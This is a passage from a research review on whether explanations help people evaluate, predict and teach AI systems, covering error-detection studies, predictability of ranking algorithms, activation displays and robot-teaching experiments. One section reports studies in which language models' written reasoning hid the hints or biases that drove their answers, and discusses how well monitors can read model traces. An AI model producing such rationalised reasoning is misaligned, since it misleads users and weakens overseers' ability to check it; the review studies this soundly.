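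But the maze experiments made it unusually easy for explanations to help users catch errors. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall, so anyone who looked carefully enough would find the error. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may have no visible flaw.

### Written reasoning from language models

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested which ways of presenting a language model's reasoning help people find mistakes. They used OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, to solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They then planted a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the results.

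Fifty participants each looked for errors in one problem, presented in all six formats, only some of which contained an error. They also rated how much they would rely on the reasoning in a second problem, and chose a favourite format at the end.

| Format | Favourite of | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Willingness to rely (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
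| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Most common result of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |

Lim and colleagues emphasise the mismatch between the formats people liked and the formats that helped them. It is clearest for plans, the most popular format, with which people located only 57% of the errors. The mismatch is weaker for the smaller-problems format, which helped people locate errors almost as well as plain reasoning did and was equally popular. However, this format led people to see the most errors that weren't there, even though they most often chose it as the best for critical evaluation.

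These differences rest on few judgments, because each person judged each format only once in the error task. The gap between the highest and lowest false-alarm rates reflects the answers of a handful of people. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so someone who had already read a correct solution could spot a changed number by comparison. The random order kept this from favoring any one format, but the repetition probably made errors easier to find than in ordinary use, where a user sees one answer once.

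The experiment also shows that people can read a trace without seeing how its steps fit together. In every format, participants agreed only modestly about which step mattered most. Even when the model wrote out a plan or template and then applied it, about two in five participants did not notice a change of approach.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied moral judgment, a harder case where users cannot look up the right answer. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and description of one social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

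| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), but it also fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. Park and colleagues' conclusion that people trusted a system mainly when they agreed with its verdict, however flawed its reasoning, is therefore too simple. People did respond to bad reasoning when they noticed it. Those who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it.

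The order of the questions may have strengthened this link. Participants had to say whether there was an error before they rated their trust, and someone who has just reported an error may feel obliged to give a low rating. Trusting a moral adviser because you agree with it is also not obviously irrational, since your own considered view is one of the few standards you have when there is no answer key. But agreement may remove the motive to look at the reasoning, although the experiment cannot show that this happened.

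Missing steps are more worrying than the other flaws. When a judgment that the reasoning contains an error is scored as a high rating, the AUC for telling flawed from sound reasoning is about 0.77 for contradictions and 0.75 for invented details, but only 0.62 for missing steps. To notice a gap, a reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case they were not fooled. But Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common flaw in six models' unaltered reasoning.

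A confident tone made errors harder to notice. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely". Their trust hardly changed, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that stated certainty strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. Perhaps this is because people have their own opinions about moral questions but had few about the trivia.

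Using another AI to check the reasoning does not remove the problem. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues had six models look for the same errors, and missing steps were again the hardest to find. A prompt that specifically asked about missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it also led the checker to flag half of the sound reasoning as flawed.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether other features of an answer could help people rely on it appropriately. They first watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they had in some of the older experiments. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when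 its explanation was inconsistent.

Both findings fit Fok's account. Users can check an answer against a source, and they can notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject. But many wrong explanations are consistent, and a source helps only if it is relevant and the user is willing to open it. It would not make sense for developers to add inconsistencies on purpose, though an interface could point out those that occur.

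### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can also mislead users about their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices worked. People usually lowered their ratings afterwards.

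Chromik and colleagues (*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 2021) looked for the same illusion in users of AI explanations. They showed people without technical training how much each input had contributed to individual predictions, and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, people felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

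People who give a lower rating may still have learned something, since a difficult test can make even knowledgeable people more modest. The illusion matters when a user reads an explanation and decides how far to trust a system before using what she understood. With a chatbot, this may be most of the time, because she can read its reasons, feel satisfied and move on.

Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, suggests that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. This could help explain why longer explanations made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident but no better at recognising right answers. As a counterexample, Koch cites von Zahn and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations could help people judge their own knowledge and decide what to delegate when the explanations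 made clear how the model's reasoning differed from their own. Unlike a one-sided case for an answer, such a comparison gives users something to test their own view against.

### Whether the trace describes the real process

Even a careful reader can be misled if a model's written reasoning is not what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models tended to follow the pattern and choose A, but their written reasoning gave other justifications and did not mention the pattern. This and other biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0, which are now very old.

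Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether newer models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, produce more faithful traces. The test put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the other cases, a user reading the trace would have seen what looked like an independent argument for an answer the model had taken from the hint.

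Such tests may exaggerate the problem for harder tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing about it. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a trace can be either a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway or part of the computation that produces the answer. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its steps, the trace has to contain some of that computation, but it can still omit other influences, such as a bias towards the conclusion the user seems to want.

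Researchers at AI companies now often study a related property, monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its trace. In a December 2025 paper, OpenAI found that most of the leading models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In September 2026, it stated that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable. Results from one generation of models therefore may not hold for the next.

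Monitorability is also easier to achieve than usefulness to an ordinary user. A monitor can be another AI system that reads thousands of traces in full, looking for particular kinds of misbehaviour, whereas a user reads one trace, often in a hurry, and some products show only a summary.

### What an unfaithful trace can still do

An explanation can help a user check an answer even if it doesn't accurately describe how the answer was produced. The maze experiments, which involved no real AI, show this. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose the suggestions and generated the highlighted paths themselves, so the paths could not have been faithful accounts of a system's reasoning. The paths still helped people reject wrong exits in the hardest mazes, because people could check whether a path reached the exit without crossing a wall.

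The same applies to some of what language models write. If a model's output states that 17 × 24 is 408 because 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, a user can confirm each step and the sum. The steps are evidence for the answer because she can see that they are correct and sufficient, whether the model calculated the answer this way, retrieved it from memory or copied it from a hint.

Advice about people is different, because checking the stated reason may not be enough. If a model recommends rejecting a job applicant because he lacks experience, an employer can check his experience, but she cannot learn from this whether the model would have recommended another applicant with the same record. If his name or age influenced the recommendation, a trace that omits this leaves her without the information she needs. In the asthma case, the patient could look up whether her symptoms were warning signs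 of respiratory failure, which would be enough to reject the advice to wait. She would not learn why the system gave that advice, or whether it would make the same mistake with someone else.

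## Experiments on whether users can predict what a system will do

Researchers can test how well people predict what a system will do, such as whether ChatGPT Health would make the same mistake with another patient. They show people some of the system's behaviour, ask them to predict more of it, and count the correct answers. This is a stricter test than asking for a trust rating, which can't be marked right or wrong. Someone who has learned nothing about a system can still give a plausible rating, but her predictions will usually be little better than chance.

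Predicting a system's behaviour is also different from spotting its errors. If a system is right 95% of the time, an expert who assumes it is always right will predict 95% of its answers but none of its mistakes. In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people best at predicting the model's prices were no better at correcting them. Popowski and colleagues write that users often need some knowledge of a system's internals to detect errors, because they need to know what the system does when it fails.

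### Predicting how an algorithm ranks posts

To find out when people can predict an algorithm, Popowski and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from Twitter/X. Participants received no description of the algorithm, but spent at least a minute studying a feed with highly ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked ones at the bottom. They then practised on 10 pairs of new posts, picking the one they thought the algorithm ranked higher and learning each time whether they were right. Finally, they judged 30 more pairs without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

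The theory behind the experiment has three conditions. An algorithm is *available* if the concept it uses comes easily to mind when people see what it does. It is *compact* if people can treat its behaviour as a single idea, as many do when they group likes, views and reposts under "engagement". It is *aligned* if it applies the concept as the user would, which it won't if it makes many errors or if people disagree about what the concept covers. Six of the algorithms show how these conditions differ from technical simplicity:

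| What the algorithm ranks by | How it works | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | A count | None |
| Severe toxicity | A deep-learning model that real platforms use for moderation | None |
| Writing quality | Ratings by GPT-4o | None |
| First-person pronouns | A count | Available |
| Writing quality, in reverse order for posts on one side of the median number of likes | Ratings by GPT-4o and a count | Compact |
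| Likes, with some posts swapped at random | A count plus noise | Aligned |

People's predictions were 85% accurate on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, compared with 54% for the 20 that failed at least one. Even the least predictable algorithm that met all three conditions (79.6%) was easier to predict than the most predictable one that failed any (61.6%). Meeting only one or two conditions did not significantly improve accuracy.

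Participants could predict a ranker that used a large language model, GPT-4o, to assess writing quality because people notice good and bad writing whenever they read. They could not predict one that counted the word "I", since hardly anyone thinks of doing that when reading about politics. They guessed more familiar factors instead. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought that it mattered.

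People who found the rule could nearly always apply it, so the difficulty was in finding it. Participants who exactly described their algorithm's rule predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, while those who had it completely wrong predicted 55%. Only 133 people identified the rule or came close, and 125 of them had an algorithm that met all three conditions. Telling participants in one sentence that "this feed favours posts with many first-person pronouns" would therefore probably have made the word count easy to predict. The experiment did not test this, but if it is true, very little transparency can be enough when users lack only a concept that they would understand once told.

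### Whether the three conditions are necessary and sufficient

Popowski and colleagues claim that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three conditions. The "if" half is nearly true by definition, because someone who recognises a concept, can keep it in mind and applies it exactly as the algorithm does will make the same choices. The experiment can test whether researchers can tell in advance which algorithms will meet the conditions, and the gap between 61.6% and 79.6%, in a preregistered study, is good evidence that they can.

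The study's design made this easier, though. The researchers classified the algorithms by their own judgment, chose clear cases, and admit that some were quite contrived. Each test pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. People would presumably have done worse with posts ranked close together, and most of the comparisons that decide what a user sees first are between such posts.

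The "only if" half is weaker because people can predict well with the wrong rule. One participant put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Different rules often produce the same order. On the posts in the study, ranking by writing quality and ranking by lack of toxicity gave the same order for 85% of pairs. A user who predicts this way has functional understanding only as long as the posts keep their accidental patterns.

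An earlier version of the study produced an exception to the theory. People did better than chance at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views, even though the researchers had classified it as not compact. They traced this to similar accidental patterns in the posts, and accuracy fell in a follow-up that used posts without them. They then dropped the algorithm from the final study, partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case. The decision was reasonable and they reported it openly, but it removed the kind of case most likely to contradict the strict claim that people can predict an algorithm only if it is compact.

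Users' low accuracy on the algorithms with added noise is also poor evidence of misunderstanding. Nobody can predict a random swap, so some of their errors were unavoidable.

People predict a system well when one familiar idea describes what it does, and rarely otherwise. One such idea describes a language model that sorts posts by topic, but no single idea covers everything a general-purpose chatbot can and cannot do.

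### Guessing a model's abilities from a few answers

Chatbot users have to guess how a model will do on a new question from how it did on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function, and argue that it determines how useful a model is in practice. They define a model's performance as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

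where *h(x | f)* is how often people give question *x* to model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A standard benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. Here the mix depends on what people believe about the model, so a better model can score worse.

Their example compares two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. A user who sees the second model handle multivariable calculus gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The user is better off with the second model if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, and with the first if it does more.

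Vafa and colleagues measured how people generalise by asking them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them how a model had answered a different question, and letting them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt a revision.

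They then trained a program to predict these changes of mind and used it to estimate where people would use various language models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models, including GPT-4, could do worse, because a short interaction made people overconfident about them. This result is based on predicted choices rather than on people using the models for real work, and the models are now old. Newer ones may have fewer surprising gaps. But the problem arises wherever abilities are uneven, and ChatGPT Health's results in 2026, which were good on moderate cases and poor on emergencies, show the kind of unevenness that would mislead users.

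People may generalise this way because it works when they judge other people. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a related error. When people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a set of decision problems, their predictions were, on average, substantially closer to human choices than to the model's.

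### Learning which errors a system makes

A user who cannot predict individual mistakes might still learn what kind to expect. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project in which people watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. A simulated assistant gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Its errors were split evenly between missed stalls and false alarms for one group, while nine in ten were missed stalls for the second group and nine in ten were false alarms for the third.

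Participants judged 40 videos with the assistant's advice, learning the correct answer after each, and then 40 more without feedback. Afterwards, Inkpen and colleagues asked which kind of vessel the assistant got wrong more often. Of the 33 people who answered in the two groups where the assistant made more errors on one kind, only 9 chose correctly, 3 chose the other kind, and 21 thought the errors were equal.

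Participants in those groups had enough evidence to detect the pattern. Each received feedback on ten errors, nine of them of the same kind, and an assistant equally likely to make either kind would produce a split that extreme only about 2% of the time. In the city-photograph experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, 10 practice cases could not have revealed the AI's overconfidence. The pattern in the video study may still have been hard to notice, because the ten errors were scattered among 40 videos and participants also had the videos themselves to think about. At least most participants did not overestimate what they had learned, since 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors the assistant made.

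Some of them still benefited from an assistant with lopsided errors. Volunteers of middling skill improved from 70% to 80% with the assistant that raised false alarms, while the gains with the other two were smaller and not statistically significant. Participants tended to miss stalls on their own, but this assistant rarely missed them, and participants could look again when it flagged one. They accepted about a third of its errors, compared with about half for the assistant that missed stalls. Only eight people of middling skill had the false-alarm assistant, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, developers who cannot teach users where a system fails may be able to design it to make errors that users are more likely to catch.

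### Showing users a model's internal state

In all these experiments, participants had to infer what a system would do from its outputs. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) instead showed users readings from inside a chatbot. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), an earlier study of a similar display, users misjudged 11 of 15 traits when predicting how a chatbot they were designing would behave.

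The readings come from a network's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Karny and colleagues reduced these to scores for six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. For empathy, they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions with empathy and then without it. Subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first gave a direction, *v*. The score at any point in a conversation is how far the current activations, *a*, extend along that direction:

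$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The researchers took this reading just before each reply and rescaled it, so that −1 meant strongly unempathetic and 1 strongly empathetic.

Each of 246 people chatted for 10 minutes with an ordinary assistant and for 10 minutes with a chatbot that was willing to role-play, in varying order. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again had none, 85 saw a fixed chart of the scores that the chatbot's written instructions produced, and 80 saw a chart that changed with every message, along with a history of each score. Participants rated the six traits before each chat, after reading the chatbot's instructions, and again afterwards. Their error was the typical distance between their ratings and the scores:

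$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}$$

Karny and colleagues call this calibration, though it does not involve stated probabilities.

In the first session, the average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.64 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-play chatbot. Random ratings would have done about as well, with an error of 0.58 if every true score were 0 and 0.70 if every true score were 0.4 away from 0. In the second session, people with either display had smaller errors after the chat than people without one. The effect was modest (0.36 standard deviations), so about 64% of people with a display would do better than the average person without one. People with the changing chart did better than people with the fixed one by a similar margin, and the benefit appeared mainly with the role-play chatbot.

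People without a display did not become more accurate, but they rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end than at the start. People with displays showed no significant increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays tempered overconfidence. That is plausible, but the increase among people without a display was only just significant (p = 0.046), and Karny and colleagues do not report a direct comparison between the groups' changes.

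A more serious problem is that participants' ratings were graded against the same scores the display showed. The only real prediction in the study came before the second chat, and participants could see the display while they made it, so the improvement on that task mostly shows that they could read the display. The ratings after the chat required more thought, because people had to sum up a whole conversation. Even so, the result shows that a display brings people's opinions closer to the scores on it, and whether those opinions also become more accurate depends on how accurate the scores are.

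The scores tracked how strongly the researchers had written each trait into a set of test instructions, explaining at least 90% of the variance for every trait. It is less clear that the scores track what users experience. One participant asked the role-play chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the chart, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, calling it "very kind and empathetic". Its empathy score was negative on every turn, although the replies read as supportive. The researchers count this as the largest possible miss, but a reader of the conversation might well agree with the participant. Reading the chatbot's replies also moved people's ratings further from the scores after the first chats, which raises the same doubt.

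The experiment also can't show that the information had to come from inside the model. Users saw a few familiar words with a level beside each, not the activations themselves. This display is close to what a designer following Popowski's theory would choose. Another language model could have rated the chatbot's replies for the same traits, and a chart of those ratings might have helped just as much, but no group saw one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a well-chosen summary helps than that internal information does.

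Internal readings would have a clear advantage if they showed information missing from the text. Karny and colleagues give the example of a model that puts agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy when its reply shows no sign of this. A fairer test would ask users to predict something the display doesn't show, such as whether the chatbot will give in when someone insists on a false claim. It would compare people who see activation scores with people who see scores based on the text. It would also need preregistered hypotheses and a larger model than the one in this study.

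## Experiments in which people teach a system

People who correct a system, label its training examples or show it how to do a task need to know what it has not yet learned, as well as whether its answers are right, to decide what to show it next and when to stop. Teaching experiments can test whether transparency helps them, and the system's performance afterwards is a clear measure of success.

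### The teaching loop

Teaching is a loop with four steps. The learner acts, and the teacher infers from the action what the learner knows. She then picks the example or correction she expects to teach it the most. The learner updates and acts again.

A common kind of learner gives a probability to every rule it considers possible. After each demonstration, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto p(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

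Here *θ* is a possible rule, *b(θ)* is its probability before the demonstration, and *b′(θ)* is its probability afterwards. The term *p(a | s, θ)* is the probability that the teacher would take action *a* in situation *s* if the rule were true.

In an invented example, a teacher shows a robot how to sort objects into bins. The robot considers two rules, "nearest bin" and "bin of the same shape". The shape rule is right, but the robot starts with odds of 16 to 1 against it. Each time the teacher puts an object into a matching bin that is not the nearest, the robot multiplies the odds in favour of the shape rule by four. She wants to stop when the robot gives that rule a probability of at least 90%. She knows how the robot updates its odds but has to guess its starting odds.

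| Teacher's guess of the starting odds against the shape rule | She stops after | Robot's real probability for the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (overestimates the robot) | 2 examples | 50% |
| 16 to 1 (correct) | 4 examples | 94% |
| 256 to 1 (underestimates the robot) | 6 examples | 99.6% |

The teacher who overestimates the robot leaves it undecided between the two rules, while the one who underestimates it gives two more examples than it needs. A teacher can also choose useless examples. If the bin nearest an object matches its shape, both rules predict the same action, so the example doesn't change the odds. A teacher unaware of the robot's bias could show it dozens of such objects and see no sign of a problem.

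### A robot that shows what it expects

*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested a way to give teachers this information without interrupting them. Whenever the teacher picked up an object, the robot moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go, and it moved faster when it was more confident.

In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects that lay in two rings around three bins. Inner-ring objects belonged in the nearest bin and outer-ring objects in the bin of the same shape. Participants had to use as few examples as possible while making sure that the character learned both rules. Each person taught one of three learners, assigned at random:

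- a learner with no initial preference among the possible rules
- a learner that strongly expected every object to go in the nearest bin
- a learner that could not represent shape, and so could never learn the outer-ring rule

To measure how wrong people were about the learner, the researchers calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{rating} - \text{performance}$$

for each rule. The rating was how well the person thought the learner understood the rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Performance was the average probability that the learner gave to the right bin. A positive gap means that the teacher overestimated the learner. The two scales are not really the same, because someone who picks the second-highest option on a questionnaire isn't claiming that the learner is right 75% of the time. A gap of zero is therefore weaker evidence of an accurate belief than a fall in the gap is of an improved one.

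Each participant taught the learner once without feedback and then once with it. Feedback had different effects on the three learners:

| Learner | Gap | What people taught | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Fell for both rules | No clear shift | No significant change |
| Expected the nearest bin | No significant fall | More outer-ring objects | Improved |
| Could not represent shape | Fell for the outer-ring rule | More outer-ring objects, and more examples in total | Got worse |

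The only learner that improved was the one whose teachers' overall estimates did not improve significantly. These teachers may not have needed better estimates, because when the character headed for the wrong bin, they could see which kind of object to demonstrate next.

People who taught the learner that could not represent shape eventually realised it was failing, but they persisted longer with the outer-ring rule first. Their extra examples probably did harm because a learner that cannot represent shape has to fit them using another feature, such as distance. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, an ideal teacher soon recognised that a feature was missing, but the researchers had included that possibility among its hypotheses. A person who has never considered that a robot might be unable to represent shape will see each wrong guess as a reason to give another example.

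The round with feedback always came second, so practice could explain some of the changes. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who saw the feedback first would have known how the learner worked when they began the round without it. But practice alone does not easily explain why one learner improved and another got worse.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 17 students and a real robot, which expected the nearest bin and turned its head towards the bin it predicted. Nobody told the students what the head movements meant. Nine worked it out, and they showed the robot more outer-ring objects and taught it better. The others thought that it was looking at where the object had been, or nodding, and their teaching didn't improve. The speed of the head movements indicated the robot's confidence, but hardly anyone noticed that it varied. The sample is tiny, but the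 result suggests that users can see an accurate signal without recognising it as information about the system.

### What the teacher meant and what the learner learned

A learner can also take a different lesson from an example than the teacher intended. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, studied this with 150 people who taught a virtual robot a puzzle like Sudoku, played with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. Participants showed the robot three tokens at a time. For example, three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that shapes must differ. Participants had to discover for themselves, within 25 turns, how the robot learned from the tokens.

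On every turn they also wrote, in at most ten words, what they meant to teach. The robot never saw these words. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, matched them to the robot's list of concepts, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{mismatch} = 1 - \frac{\text{concepts both intended and learned}}{\text{concepts learned}}$$

with a value of 1 when the robot learned nothing. One group of 50 received feedback based on the running average of this score. Another group found out only whether the robot had learned anything on the last turn, and the third received neither. All of them saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every five turns.

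The formula wrongly gives a perfect score of 0 to someone who tries to teach different shapes and different colours but succeeds only with colours, because she intended everything the robot learned. Richter and colleagues give this case a score of 0.5, which would be the result of dividing by the number of intended concepts. It is therefore unclear exactly what the feedback rewarded.

Participants who received feedback on their intentions scored 80.9% of the maximum, compared with 73.4% for those who received feedback on performance and 68.3% for those who received neither. The advantage over performance feedback only just reached significance on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The evidence for an advantage over no feedback is stronger (p = 0.003).

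The better teachers did not feel they understood the robot better. Their average rating for having a correct mental model of how it learned was 2.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. Richter and colleagues infer better understanding from the faster teaching, although they acknowledge finding no gain in explicit understanding. They also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people given feedback on their intentions were not praised for accidental successes. If a participant meant to teach "large" and accidentally taught "small", performance feedback still indicated success. Removing that false encouragement could improve her teaching even if she never worked out how the robot learned.

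In most experiments where people teach a system, researchers decide in advance what kind of help a teacher can give. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, instead showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of training and asked how they would help each one. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. The researchers used the 204 answers to build a framework that divides a teaching decision into a trigger, an objective, a signal and a strategy. For example, if a teacher sees a robot's arm swing sideways and advises the robot to make shorter movements, the swing is the trigger, precision is the objective, the advice is the signal, and guiding the robot step by step is the strategy.

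Not everyone wanted to guide the robot in this way. Some people wanted to act as engineers and give it a sensor or a better algorithm, and others wanted to make the task easier. Only the engineers' approach could have helped Huang and colleagues' learner that lacked a concept of shape, but participants in that experiment could only give more examples. Other people wanted to tell the cleaning robot where the dirt and furniture were. The robot learned by trial and error and could not use this information, so their answers also show a mistaken mental model. Hilpert and colleagues' participants could not intervene, so the study shows what kinds of help people think of, not which kinds would work.

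### Explaining the goals a system has inferred

A robot can show the goals it has inferred as well as its next move. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider a person and a machine working together when only the person knows the goal. The machine infers a reward function from her behaviour. To teach it well, she would have to keep track of what it has inferred so far, which may be more than she can manage. Sanneman and Shah therefore propose that the machine explain its current estimate to her. They named this approach in *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023).

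In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features. A delivery robot might infer a weight of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for avoiding breakages. An owner who cares mostly about breakages can see the mistake immediately from these weights and correct it. If she only watched the robot, she might not notice until it had to choose between a fast route and a smooth one.

Explanations of a reward can describe the features and their weights or demonstrate the behaviour that follows from them. A complete list of weights is the most direct, but Sanneman and Shah point out that people may not be able to work out the plan it implies. With a demonstration, the owner sees the route but has to guess the reason for it. Sanneman (2023), in a thesis also called *Transparent Value Alignment*, found in a statistical analysis of an experiment that agreement between people and machines had two components: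 whether they gave similar weight to similar features, and whether they would act similarly given the same reward. The owner could therefore approve the robot's weights and still be surprised by its route. The thesis also reports a trade-off between complete information and workload, as the information bottleneck experiments did.

An explanation can reveal a mistake before it affects behaviour. Suppose a self-driving car slows down for a person walking a dog. If its explanation shows that the dog had very little weight in the decision, the car slowed for the person and might not slow for a dog on its own. Mahmud et al. (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, use explanations to find and correct such mistakes. The system explains its learned reward in test situations, and a tester accepts or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the system offers alternatives and uses the tester's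 response to improve the reward. Mahmud et al. report that the method worked in five domains. It requires an explicit reward function, so that the explanation can be faithful.

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 135 people each commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe path across a map. Only the commander knew how important it was to save time, investigate bombs, explore and collect resources. The scouts proposed moves, the commander accepted or rejected each one, and the scouts revised their estimate of the commander's priorities. They were programmed on the assumption that the commander was trying to teach them, so their estimate also accounted for the responses the commander could have given but didn't.

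One group saw only the proposals. A second also saw a one-sentence reason for each proposal, and a third saw the reason, the proposal's costs and how the scouts' estimate was changing. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so any difference in what the scouts learned came from people's responses.

Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's *τ* to compare the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking. *τ* is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals were tied, the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs in the right order. Both kinds of explanation clearly helped, but the difference between them was not significant.

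Full explanations gave people a more accurate picture of what the scouts had inferred. People who saw only proposals did not improve at this during the game, which suggests that watching the scouts' behaviour taught them little about its purpose. But the more accurate picture didn't produce significantly better teaching. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had no attention left for the details, or that the available responses were too crude. Commanders had three proposals to accept or reject, which allowed only eight possible responses per round, and they could often find the best one with a limited understanding of the scouts. How much a teacher needs to understand therefore depends partly on how much she can express. People's trust did not differ significantly between the groups either, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected either effect.

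### Correcting a classifier's reasons

People can make more use of what they understand when they can give a system richer feedback. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her email program to sort messages into folders. If she moves a message from Bob about hockey into the sports folder, the program may learn that messages from Bob belong there, because her label gives the right answer but not the reason for it.

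Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages about hockey and baseball with a simple classifier that multiplies scores for how typical each word is of each topic and also accounts for how many messages are in each folder. Users saw the words that had influenced a prediction, with more influential words in larger type. They could add words, remove them or change their importance, and see how the predictions changed. Kulesza and colleagues call this explanatory debugging, because the system explains its predictions to the user, who then explains corrections back to it.

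In their evaluation, the approach increased people's understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as with a traditional system. This was an unusually favourable case. The classifier adds up evidence from words, so a display of words can be both faithful and readable, and the user can change every part of the explanation. A large language model has no comparable list of reasons that a user could edit.

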